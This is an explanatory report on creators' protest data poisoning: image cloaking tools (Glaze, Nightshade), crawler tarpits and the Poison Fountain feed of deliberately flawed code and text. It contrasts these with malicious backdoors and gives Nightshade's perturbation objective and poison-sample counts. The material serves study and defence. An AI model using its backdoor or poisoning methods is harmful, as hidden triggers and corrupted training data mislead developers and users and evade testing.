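# Protest data poisoning by creators and its effect on defences against malicious backdoors

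## What is protest poisoning, and how does it differ from a malicious backdoor?

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Security researchers have studied it as an attack since the 2000s, when the targets were spam filters and similar systems. Since 2023, artists, programmers and website owners who object to AI training have used it as a protest. Some alter their pictures before posting them. Others set their web servers to answer AI companies' data-collecting programs with nonsense, or with false text and code. "Protest poisoning" here covers all of this, including tools that mainly obstruct data collection and corrupt the data only as a side effect. "Protest material" means the tools' output.

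Attackers can use the same web data to plant a backdoor, which is worse than protest poisoning. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase, pattern or situation. Without the trigger the model works normally, so its developers may never notice the backdoor. Protesters and backdoor attackers can both reach a model through public web pages, and their data has to get past the same filters.

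### How web pages and pictures become training data

Collecting training data begins with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and stores their content. Some crawlers belong to AI companies, which do not publish what they fetch. Another feeds Common Crawl, a public archive used to build several large training sets for language models. A raw crawl is mostly unusable, so developers pass it through a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of protest tools and the Reddit communities that discuss them, reports that the pipeline usually extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and then removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores what is left. Developers therefore select documents largely by surface features,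 assuming that the content of a well-formed page is sound.

The text that survives is used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to give it a particular skill or manner. They often get this dataset from outside contractors, which gives attackers a second opportunity to insert poisoned data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out.

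Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, usually the alternative text that a web page holds in case a picture fails to load. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LAION, a collection of 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages. Its compilers removed pairs whose captions were very short or didn't match the picture, but they removed little else and did not exclude copyrighted work. Training an image generator from scratch is expensive: *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, took about 150,000 hours of processor time, or $600,000. Companies therefore tend to keep updating an existing model with newly collected pictures. This means a picture that an artist alters today can affect the next version of a model, though not one that is already finished.

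By contrast, a hobbyist can fine-tune an image model. According to the Glaze paper, some 20 pictures by one artist and a cheap graphics card are enough to teach an open model that artist's style in under 20 minutes.

Whichever route the data takes, a protester controls only what a website sends to a crawler. The developer decides everything after that, from how to extract the data to whether to train on it. An outsider trying to plant a backdoor has the same limited control.

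### Two aims of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants. An availability attack disrupts other people's use of a system, which a poisoner can do by making the model worse in general. An integrity attack makes the system go wrong in a way the attacker chose. NIST lists two main ways to do this with training data alone. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning changes the output when the input contains a pattern that was also in the poisoned training samples.

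The backdoor attacker must therefore act both before training and after release, when someone has to supply the trigger. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires control over data at both stages. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), wrongly labelled data can lower a model's overall performance, while a backdoor leaves performance on clean inputs intact.

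Zhang and colleagues apply the same two terms to protest tools, but with a different meaning. They class traps that waste a crawler's time as availability attacks, although these traps disrupt the crawler rather than the model. They harm the model only if their junk also gets into its training data.

### The tools and their makers' reasons

In 2022 artists began writing to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, according to *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art* in Scientific American. The two had built Fawkes, a program that altered photographs to defeat facial recognition, and the artists wanted to know if it could protect a style of painting. It could not, so the team built Glaze, the first of the tools, and released it for free in March 2023. Glaze has no business model, according to its University of Chicago page.

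Glaze adds a perturbation to an image, a small change to the pixels that people can hardly see but that alters how a model represents the image. A model that trains on the treated pictures learns the wrong style. Glaze is meant to prevent style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a model on an artist's work and then produces new pictures in that style. In one early case, a Reddit user copied the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away as a download. When the Glaze team surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, 97% of the artists expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. The team was more surprised by how many objected to the taking of the pictures rather than to AI art itself. One respondent wrote that, with permission and payment, "I would have no problem."

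Nightshade, which the same group described in 2023 and released in January 2024, targets the general-purpose model instead of the individual copyist. Its perturbations teach a model to confuse one concept with another, so that a request for a dog produces a cat. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, through opt-out lists or a file called robots.txt, but nothing forces crawlers to comply and nobody can check whether they do. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), the researchers said that they wanted "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data so costly that paying for licences is the better choice. Zhang and colleagues classify both programs as image cloaking, the practice of adding a perturbation to artwork before publishing it, although Nightshade is also data poisoning in the full sense.

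Protest poisoning then spread to text, over a different complaint. In January 2025 a programmer who goes by Aaron B. released Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit, which is software that answers a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. heise online's *Nepenthes* traces the tool to his annoyance with AI companies' crawling, at a time when some were already trying to get round robots.txt. In a description quoted by 404 Media, he says it can be used defensively, to hide a site's real pages among false ones, or offensively, by people who "just want to see these AI models burn". The project page also states the hope that the babble would speed up model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-made text.

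Iocaine appeared in the same month. Its author, Gergely Nagy, hosts his own websites on a small rented server, and he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that aggressive crawlers repeatedly put them at risk of going offline. During one wave he counted about 4,000 requests a second and 20,000 open connections, and the server went down for several hours. Nagy modelled the first version on Nepenthes, but had the web server send suspected crawlers into the maze instead of waiting for them to follow a link.

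Nagy serves junk rather than error messages mainly to reduce the load on his server. When he returned errors, some crawlers came back in disguise and in greater numbers, but they kept reading when he gave them junk pages. The made-up addresses on those pages let him recognise the next crawler that requested one. He also told the podcast that he wanted to make crawler operators' lives "a living hell", and the notes to a later release of Iocaine end with a call to make AI poisoning the norm.

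Poison Fountain has a much broader target. It is a poisoning service that supplies websites with fluent but deliberately wrong text or code to pass on to crawlers. Zhang and colleagues date it to December 2025; Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, dates it to the first days of January. On their website, the project's members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous member, who said that the people behind the project work for large American AI companies, told *The Register* that regulation could no longer stop a technology already spread across the world, and that "what's left is weapons". Their objection is not about consent or payment, so a developer who licensed every page would still be a target.

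With the fonts of 2026, designers return to the older grievance. ShieldFont, by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, shows readers different text from what is in a web page's code. The code contains altered sentences, with about a quarter of the words replaced by others of the same grammatical type, and the font displays the original words on the screen, as TechSpot explains. Design Compass, in *Shield Font, a typeface against AI scraping* (2026), reports that the project opposes the habit of treating everything public as free training data, not AI itself. Two other fonts, Ghost Font and Decoy Font from the studio Mixfont, try to make text unreadable to AI systems that look at the page as an image, according to PLAI's *New Font Promises to Obscure Text From AI* (2026). These two fonts are obstruction and hardly poisoning, because they withhold text without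 putting anything false in its place.

In the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues examined, Nightshade came up 465 times and Glaze 446, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain, 8 for Nepenthes and 3 for Iocaine. On that evidence, protest poisoning has so far mostly involved artists and pictures, though Reddit is a poor guide to what server administrators install.

### What sets a backdoor apart

A good filter defeats a backdoor attacker but still gives an artist what they want, which is to keep their pictures out of training. Shawn Shan, the lead author of both Chicago papers, told Jon Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that AI companies might well learn to detect and discard the altered pictures, and added, "In some sense, we also win in those cases." Poison Fountain resembles the backdoor attacker in this respect, because discarded text can't damage a model.

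Protest poisoners and backdoor attackers also want different things from the resulting model. A backdoor is useful only in a model that people trust and use, so the attacker needs the model to perform well without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an attacker who wants the backdoor to work reliably when the trigger is present and the model to behave as usual when it is absent. Ordinary testing can miss such a backdoor entirely. Nightshade needs no secret trigger and works on everyday prompts, so anyone who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see that something has gone wrong.

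Protesters and backdoor attackers both hide their poisoned items, but protesters advertise their campaigns. The protest tools are public, with websites, manuals and press coverage, and a developer can download most of them and study what they produce. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* still advises artists against labelling their treated pictures, because a label would let model trainers filter them out. Poison Fountain is also publicly advertised, while its output imitates ordinary technical documentation. A backdoor attacker has to hide the campaign and its effect on the model as well as the poisoned items.

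Protest poisoning and backdoors also differ in how many people are involved. One person can plant a backdoor by choosing a single trigger and a single response and repeating them across a set of documents. Image cloaking is done by many artists who have never met, each treating different pictures. Poison Fountain falls between the two. Many websites can relay its output, but one developer runs the service, wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Each version took effect on the participating sites without any action by their owners, so the owners do not choose what their sites send out.

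Of these tools, Glaze harms the narrowest group, because it spoils the model of someone who fine-tunes on one artist's work. Nightshade, if it succeeds, changes the model for all its users, most of whom never copied anybody. Shan conceded to Keegan that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it was worth it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the same worry about the wider campaign. ShieldFont can harm people who use no AI model, because blind people's screen readers also work from the code and read the false words aloud. Its makers offer a trial feature to correct this. With a backdoor, the attacker has more control over who is harmed, because the harm occurs only when the trigger appears.

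### Where the line blurs

Nightshade is an integrity attack in NIST's sense because its user chooses which concept to corrupt and which concept to put in its place. If the corrupted concept is "dog", then the word "dog" in a prompt is formally equivalent to a backdoor trigger. Nightshade differs from a backdoor in that the word is common, so the fault shows up in normal use. This is a difference of degree, and it would be smaller with a rarer word.

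The attack also becomes less specific when many people use it. In the Nightshade experiments, 250 separate attacks on different concepts left one version of Stable Diffusion unable to produce meaningful images for any prompt, so the integrity attacks together amounted to an availability attack. Nightshade also describes uses unrelated to protest, such as a car maker causing its own cars to appear whenever someone asks for a luxury car. Few users would notice this, and it is much closer in spirit to a backdoor than an artist's treated painting is.

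Poison Fountain is also hard to classify as either protest or a malicious backdoor. Its intent is hostile by any ordinary standard, yet it has no announced trigger and makes no secret of its purpose. Zhang and colleagues count poisoning services as integrity attacks because they serve false content that looks normal, but the project's own statement describes general damage, which is closer to an availability attack. Developers therefore cannot identify dangerous documents by motive alone, and a filter cannot detect motive anyway, since it only processes a page or picture and keeps or drops it.

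Whether protest poisoning affects defences against backdoors depends on how much protest material reaches the training data and what the filters do with it. It is harder to tell whether removing this material also helps developers find backdoors, or whether its presence makes backdoors easier to miss.

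## How do image poisoning tools work?

Glaze and Nightshade have different targets but share most of their method, which depends on how an image generator represents pictures internally.

### Feature space

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from compressed versions of pictures rather than directly from their pixels. Its feature extractor, or encoder, turns each picture into a much shorter list of numbers that captures its objects, layout, colours and style. These numbers serve as the coordinates of a point in feature space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. Pictures with similar features lie close together in this space, which Scientific American likens to an internal map that the model uses to turn a prompt into a picture.

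During training, the software adds random noise to a picture's coordinates and has the model predict the noise, using the caption as a clue. After many millions of captioned pictures, the model has linked words to regions of the map, "dog" to one region and "impressionism" to another. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then converts the result into pixels.

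Distance on this map poorly reflects how different two pictures look to people. Thousands of pixel changes, each too faint to notice, can together move a picture a long way. Micah Goldblum, a New York University computer scientist who has developed similar tools, compares the effect to an optical illusion. Because the generator trains on the encoder's output, it learns from the picture's new position.

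*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls Glaze and Nightshade "encoder attacks" because both target this compression step. Other tools try to make the noise prediction fail instead. Encoder attacks suit artists because Stable Diffusion's encoder is public. An artist's own computer can calculate how the encoder will represent an altered picture, without access to anyone's training process.

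However, a perturbation is only certain to work against the encoder the artist used to calculate it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) points out that such protections assume a fixed model, and cites a method that neutralises existing perturbations by slightly retraining the encoder.

### Glaze: moving an artist's style

Fawkes, the Chicago group's earlier program for photographs of faces, could not protect paintings. A face-recognition model's features mainly record who somebody is, but an image generator's features record nearly everything in a picture because the generator has to rebuild the whole picture from them. A general-purpose perturbation therefore mostly changes features that describe the subject, shapes and setting, which an artist doesn't need to hide. So, according to Shan and colleagues, Glaze had to change only the features related to style, although nobody can define "style"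 mathematically.

Glaze uses another AI model to isolate an artist's style. It first picks a target style that differs from the artist's own. In the published tests, it measured how far 1,119 candidate styles, such as Monet's Impressionist painting, were from the artist's work in feature space. It then picked one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. Next, Glaze has Stable Diffusion repaint each artwork in the target style with the same content. The original and the repainted copy differ mostly in style, so the direction from one to the other in feature space roughly represents the change in style.

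Glaze then searches for a small perturbation that moves the original's features towards those of the repainted copy. The search ran for 500 rounds of adjustment and took about 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card, or 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The artist publishes the perturbed original and discards the copy.

Fine-tuning a model on these pictures teaches it to connect the artist's name with the wrong region of feature space. An image generator can produce anything between two styles, so even a partial shift shows up as a blend, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait, which is no use to a mimic who wants a convincing imitation. A face-recognition system, by contrast, gives either a right or a wrong name, so a slightly weakened cloak may leave the right name in place.

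To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues collected 26 to 34 unpublished works from each of four working artists and 30 works from each of 195 historical ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on most of each artist's pictures, with the artist's name in every caption, and asked artists to compare a sample of the imitations with the originals. The artists rated the style as successfully protected in fewer than 5% of cases when the training pictures were uncloaked, and in more than 93% when they were cloaked with Glaze. The rate stayed above 90% when the mimic's encoder differed from the artist's, and fell to 87.2% when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were cloaked. Against scenario.gg, a commercial mimicry service, it was above 92%.

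In these percentages, an imitation counts as a success for Glaze if it is low-quality or in the wrong style. That is reasonable from an artist's point of view, but it means the percentages do not measure how far the style moved.

An independent test of the released version of Glaze was less favourable. In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) used 20 of Januseva's unpublished digital drawings to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, a low-compute method that adjusts only a small part of a model. They then asked 71 people, 45 of them artists, how closely the generated images resembled the originals. The average similarity rating was 58% without protection, 51% with Glaze at its default setting and 28% at its high setting. About 61% of the respondents said they would accept the high setting on a published picture.

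The two studies are hard to compare because one reports the share of raters who saw successful protection and the other reports an average similarity score. Januseva and Zarina's unprotected imitations were also weak, so Glaze had less to disrupt. They tested only one artist, whose clean digital drawings may be hard to protect, since Glaze works better on styles closer to traditional painting. Still, an illustrator who relies on the default setting has little reason to expect a result near 93%.

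### Nightshade: making "dog" mean "cat"

Suppose an attacker wants a model to produce cats when prompted for a dog. The trivial method, which Shan described in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* interview (2023), is to post a picture of a cat and change its alternative text to "a picture of a dog". A model trained on enough of these pairs learns the wrong meaning of "dog". But the caption visibly doesn't match the picture, so a filter that compares the two can discard the pair.

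With Nightshade, the picture shows a dog and the caption correctly says so, but the features a model extracts from the picture resemble a cat's. The published method prepares these pictures in three steps.

To poison the word "dog", Nightshade first selects, from a collection of captioned pictures, those whose captions a language encoder places closest to that word. Captions that are mainly about a dog concentrate the poison's effect on that word, whereas a caption about a family picnic that happens to mention a dog would spread the effect over picnics, families and parks.

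Nightshade then uses an image generator to make anchor images, which show the substitute concept, from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". Real photographs of cats differ in breed, pose and background, so their effects on what the model learns about "dog" would partly cancel out. Generated cats are more alike, so their effects reinforce each other.

Finally, Nightshade pairs each dog picture with an anchor and looks for the perturbation that makes the following sum as small as possible:

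‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the original picture of the dog, and δ (delta) is the perturbation, the amount added to or subtracted from each pixel, so x + δ is the picture that goes online. F is the encoder, F(x + δ) is the altered dog's position in feature space, and F(x_a) is the position of the cat anchor x_a. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, added together. The first half of the sum is small when the altered dog lies close to the cat in feature space.

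The second half limits the visible damage. LPIPS is a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people, and LPIPS(δ) is the visible change that the perturbation causes. The perceptual budget p is the change allowed without penalty, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.05 for Glaze. A perturbation that scores 0.04 adds no penalty, because "max" replaces any negative result with zero. One that scores 0.08 exceeds the budget by 0.03 and adds 0.03 times α (alpha), which sets how heavily the excess visible change counts against the gain in feature space.

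Glaze minimises the same expression but uses the repainted copy of the artwork instead of the cat. Styborski and colleagues give a general version for all encoder attacks that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the pixel changes.

When a company trains a model on the altered picture, the training data pairs the word "dog" with image features typical of a cat. One such pair has little effect among thousands of accurate ones. As the number of altered pairs grows, the model increasingly associates "dog" with cat features, until it generates a cat when a user requests a dog.

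The common explanation that the AI "sees" a cat is true only of the encoder that Nightshade targeted. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examined how a network built to detect and remove perturbations represents pictures treated with both tools. The pictures still grouped by their real content, and the paper describes the change as "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". This doesn't contradict the Nightshade mechanism, since the study looked at a different network, but it shows that such a network can process the same file and still represent it mostly as a dog.

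### Why a few images can matter

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed nearly a fifth of the training set to be poisoned, which would be infeasible for a set of hundreds of millions of pictures. Nightshade avoids this problem by exploiting concept sparsity, the fact that even an enormous dataset contains few pictures of any one thing.

LAION-Aesthetic is a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures. Over 92% of the concepts in it each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000. An attacker who wants to corrupt one of these concepts competes mainly with the pictures in which it appears.

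A backdoor attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary data, so almost no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Nightshade, by contrast, has to overwrite a meaning that the model is also learning correctly from other people's pictures.

### What the experiments found

The Nightshade team tested the attack in two settings. They trained one model from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures, and they further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 more pictures each. In both settings, they mixed poisoned pictures of a concept into the training data, prompted the model for that concept, and had an image classifier and human raters judge whether the attack had worked.

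With 50 poisoned pictures, Nightshade worked 70% to 80% of the time, and in one test that was enough to make SDXL draw cows when asked for cars. At around 100 pictures the attack worked on all four models, and at 200 its success rate was above 84%. The mislabelled pictures that Shan called trivial also worked eventually, but more than five times as many were needed. Much of Nightshade's effectiveness therefore comes from choosing the captions and anchors carefully.

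The damage also spread to concepts that nobody had attacked. When the team poisoned "dog", prompts for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" also produced wrong images, because these words are close to "dog" in feature space. The effect weakened with distance and barely affected unrelated prompts. A company therefore can't repair the model just by blocking or correcting one word. The spread also makes the poisoning easier to notice, since more users will run into it.

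SDXL broke down under 250 simultaneous attacks. Its pictures scored worse than those of AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, on quality and on how well they matched the prompt. One likely reason is that the attacks pulled so many regions of the map towards unrelated ones that little of its structure survived. Each attack used its own set of poisoned pictures, so the result does not show that 250 pictures can ruin a model.

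### Why "fewer than 100 images" does not scale

The best-known claim about Nightshade is that fewer than 100 images can corrupt a concept in SDXL. That figure comes from further training an already trained model on 100,000 images. If a concept appears in 0.04% of them, the new data contains about 40 clean examples of it. The model starts with what it learned earlier, but 100 poisoned images would outnumber the new clean examples by more than two to one.

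In the 1-million-picture setting, where the model was trained from scratch, the team varied the number of clean pictures related to a concept. The number of poisoned pictures needed for success grew in proportion, at about 2% of the clean number. A concept with 2,260 clean pictures would need about 45 poisoned ones, and one with 240,000, the upper limit for most concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, would need 4,800.

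The larger number, 4,800 pictures, is only 0.0008% of the 600 million in the collection. But it is 48 times the number in the headline and covers a single concept, and all 4,800 pictures have to be collected and pass filtering. More common concepts would need more.

The 4,800 figure is also an extrapolation. It assumes that a ratio measured on a training set of 1 million pictures holds for a set 600 times as large. Nobody has checked this by training a model at that scale, so the true number could be higher or lower. *The Alignment Illusion (2025)*, which surveys attacks on image generators, places most published attacks, including Nightshade, at the fine-tuning stage.

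The smaller figure has some relevance to large companies, since they also update existing models. But a commercial update may use far more than 100,000 pictures. If it used 100 million, a concept that appears in 0.04% of them would have 40,000 clean examples, and an attacker would need about 800 poisoned ones if the 2% ratio from training from scratch carried over. When a hobbyist fine-tunes a model on a few dozen pictures, one artist can supply the entire dataset.

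### Do real artists meet the conditions?

In the experiments, one team prepared every poisoned picture, wrote or chose every caption, and added them all to the training data. Artists who download Nightshade work alone and control much less of this process.

The first difficulty is that the text near a picture has to name its subject. According to the University of Chicago's user guide, the program suggests a one-word tag for the main subject, which the artist should check and then include in the alternative text, in a caption or somewhere near the picture. If an artist posts a shaded picture of a dog with only the words "new piece, prints in the shop", nothing in the text links the picture to dogs. The picture may be left out of the training set because its caption doesn't fit. If it stays in, it has little effect on what the model associates with the word "dog".

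Some developers now use a captioning model to describe training pictures. In the Glaze tests, such a model described cloaked pictures correctly. If such models also describe Nightshade-treated pictures correctly, the caption for a poisoned picture of a dog would include the word "dog" even if the artist forgot it, and the poison would work better. If the model writes "cat" instead, the pair becomes harmless because the caption matches the picture's cat features.

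Artists also need to alter each concept in the same way. According to the guide, the attack is strongest when Nightshade alters all pictures of cars to resemble the same thing, such as cows. Users enter only the tag, so the software has to choose the substitute. If every copy of the program pairs cars with cows, strangers can reinforce each other's work without knowing it. The guide contains no list of pairings and no statement that all copies use the same ones. If the pairings differ, some pictures would pull "car" towards cows and others towards something else. This might still blur the concept, but the attack would lose the consistency that made small numbers of pictures effective in the experiments.

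Even with shared pairings, artists draw different things. The guide recommends specific tags, such as "supergirl" instead of "girl". A specific concept has fewer clean pictures to counteract the poison, but fewer artists will be poisoning it. If a thousand artists each poisoned one picture of a different subject, the model would get one poisoned example per subject, far below the 50 at which the experiments began to show strong effects.

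Artists may weaken the poison further by choosing a lower intensity to preserve the image's appearance. According to the guide, Glaze and Nightshade also "step on each other's toes a bit" when an artist applies both.

Januseva and Zarina's test comes closer to what one artist would do. They ran the same 20 drawings through Nightshade, which tagged them "character", and fine-tuned a model on the results. Average similarity to the originals fell from 58% to 47%, but they saw no sign that the model had learned a wrong concept. They attribute this to the difference between their experiment and the Nightshade team's. That difference was large, because they used only 20 pictures, a very broad tag and a training method that changes little of the model. Their result is weak evidence against Nightshade as an attack on large models, but it suggests that one portfolio will not produce the dog-to-cat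 effect by itself.

### Do the results hold for newer generators?

All the Nightshade results come from models that were current in 2023 or earlier. Januseva and Zarina's 2025 study used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was released in 2022. No published study appears to have tested Nightshade's poisoning effect on an image generator released in 2025 or 2026.

*BlurGuard* (2025) comes closest to testing image poisoning on newer models. It covers protective perturbations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, whose design differs substantially from that of earlier models. But its experiments concern editing, in which someone gives a protected picture to a trained model and asks for a changed version. The model learns nothing from the picture, so success there would not show that the same picture can poison training.

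*RAPID* (2026) lists Glaze and Nightshade among the methods it compares, but its experimenters borrowed only the two tools' mathematical objectives and did not run the programs that artists use. They used these objectives to train decoders that make a commercial generator's pictures harder to learn from.

The tools have changed little in the meantime. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page still offers version 1.0. Glaze has reached version 2.2, and an earlier update responded to a new attack on the tool, according to the university's *Glaze and Nightshade* page. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere have since reported further weaknesses in both tools.

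The effect of a Nightshade picture made today on a current model depends largely on how closely the model's encoder resembles the one Nightshade uses. In the Glaze tests, protection survived a change of encoder, which gives some reason to expect a partial effect on current models, but those encoders also date from 2023 or earlier. A direct test would require training or updating a current generator on poisoned pictures. Outside researchers could do this with open models such as FLUX.1-dev, but only the company behind a closed model, such as the generator in ChatGPT, can run the full experiment on it.

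## What do tarpits and poisoning services feed to crawlers?

Tarpits and poisoning services run on web servers and usually generate their text when a crawler requests a page, whereas artists run Glaze or Nightshade on a picture once, before posting it. Nepenthes produces nonsense that few human readers would mistake for an article, while much of Poison Fountain's output could pass for a software manual.

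### Nepenthes: endless nonsense, sent slowly

Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov text generator, a simple program that needs no AI model. The generator reads a sample text and records which words follow each word. If the sample is "the dog saw the cat and the cat saw the bird", the record looks like this:

| Word | Words that follow it |
|---|---|
| the | dog, cat, cat, bird |
| dog | saw |
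| saw | the, the |
| cat | and, saw |
| and | the |

To write a sentence, the generator starts with one word and repeatedly picks the next at random from the record. After "the" it picks "cat" half the time, because "cat" makes up two of the four entries. It might produce "the cat saw the dog saw the bird", in which every pair of neighbouring words occurs in the sample but the whole makes no sense. A longer sample makes the output more varied but no more coherent. Zhang and colleagues found a real Nepenthes page that mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

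The site owner supplies the sample text for the Markov generator. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) used Homer's *Iliad*. Zhang and colleagues ran the generator on other texts and measured the vocabulary variety of the output with a standard measure. The output scored 135 when the sample was old books and 187 when it was web text, while real web pages scored 91. A Markov generator rarely repeats a word, so a varied vocabulary doesn't show that a page makes sense.

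Nepenthes puts this text into page templates and adds random links. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, these links always lead back into Nepenthes, so each page gives a crawler more pages to download. Each address has its own text, which makes the maze look like a very large site.

The program also sends its pages slowly, so the crawler has to hold the connection open while it waits. The operator compares this to a reversed Slowloris, an attack in which a visitor ties up a server by sending requests very slowly. The idea is older than AI crawlers. *Endlessh* (2019) describes a tarpit for people trying to break into servers through remote login, and explains that a good tarpit uses more of the attacker's resources than the defender's. The Nepenthes operator had already used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay out, so the maze catches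 only those that ignore the request.

### Iocaine: links without articles

According to its documentation, version 2.0 of Gergely Nagy's iocaine only generates garbage. Any slowing down is left to the reverse proxy, the server that stands in front of a website and passes requests on. Nagy has since added a scripting engine that lets the site owner decide how to treat each request. Generating a junk page takes about as much work as sending a stored file, according to the notes to iocaine 3.5.1.

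Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and found titles, metadata, strings of words and links, but no articles. A program that extracts the main text from web pages found none on 1,999 of them, so a crawler that follows Iocaine's many links collects very little that a model could learn from.

To measure the burden on a crawler, the team ran Iocaine on their own machine and compared it with an ordinary site they built from real web text, with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On the Iocaine site, each request removed one address from the queue and added an average of 4.37 new ones, so the queue kept growing. When the team stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 pages queued.

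Such a crawl could continue through the maze indefinitely unless the crawler's owner has set a limit. With a limit of 1,500 pages per site, the crawler would make 1,105 more requests to Iocaine than to the ordinary site, a minor expense for a large company. The test counted requests but did not estimate their cost.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, offers a milder maze called AI Labyrinth. It serves AI-written pages of facts unrelated to the site. This still wastes the crawler's time, but a model trained on the pages would learn nothing false. One reader commenting on *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, objected to having an AI publish "unmoderated, unknown content from my domain". Cloudflare's customers can also block AI crawlers, and more than a million had chosen to do so by July 2025.

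### Poison Fountain: plausible errors from one source

When a site that takes part in Poison Fountain detects a crawler, it forwards the request to Poison Fountain's server, which generates a new piece of text or code and sends it back. The site then serves this as its own page.

Other programmers have built tools around the same feed. Miasma, a program for site owners, uses it by default and adds five links back to itself on each page, combining the poisoned text with a maze of links. Discourse Poison Fountain, a plug-in for forum software, adds hidden links to poisoned pages for visitors who have not logged in. By default, it also marks those pages as off limits to crawlers in robots.txt.

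Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. About half were text and half were code, and 98% were unique. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 were written as technical documentation and 7 as news. The code had a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in a large collection of real source code, and 99.7% of it followed the grammar of its programming language.

Three members of the team then read 322 of the documents, looking for four kinds of defect: use of APIs that don't exist, misuse of real APIs, false factual claims and broken logic. An API is the set of commands that one piece of software offers to others. The readers agreed closely, and the team took the majority view on each document.

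| | Documents read | With at least one defect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 164 | 109 (66.5%) |
| Text | 158 | 110 (69.6%) |
| Total | 322 | 219 (68.0%) |

Of the code documents, 57.9% misused a real API and 56.7% had broken logic. Of the text documents, 62.7% had broken logic and 41.8% stated a false fact. One news item reports on the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist, and a programming note refers to a version of Python that nobody has released. One piece of code saves an empty value when there is something to save, and tries to save the value when there is nothing. All its commands are real, so a programmer would have to follow the logic to notice the mistake.

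The readers found nothing wrong with about a third of the documents. Some of these may contain errors too subtle for the audit to catch, but evidently not every document in the feed is poisoned.

The team also gave the same instructions to six language models, and none could replace the human readers. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the right overall rate, at 64.6%, but partly because it flagged the wrong documents. All six models missed many of the defects that required reading the whole document. Stronger models than these were available by late 2026, and one of them might be able to replace the readers.

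The project's members write as "we" on their website, but Zhang and colleagues found only one developer running the service. Most other people in its Reddit forum promote it, discuss it or question whether it works.

Because sites forward requests instead of storing pages, each new version of the generator immediately changes what they all send. This is a security risk, since anyone who took over the feed would control the output of every site that relays it. It also means the audit's 68.0% describes only the feed in August 2026, and a later version could be better or worse.

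### Fonts that give readers and machines different text

A font file sets which shape a computer draws for each character, and the shape need not match the character. ShieldFont uses this to show readers the original sentence while the page's code contains altered words. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates the project to October 2025, although most of the publicity came in 2026. *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) reports that in the designers' own tests, 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the same claim as the original. The other 44.2% still did, so a model could learn much correct content from a page in ShieldFont.

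The font Sans AI appeared in the first days of December 2026. Bledsoe (2026), in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*, says the advertising agency TBWA Melbourne, RMIT University and the Australian Writers' Guild made it. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, describes it as looking like Courier but turning into nonsense when a crawler copies it.

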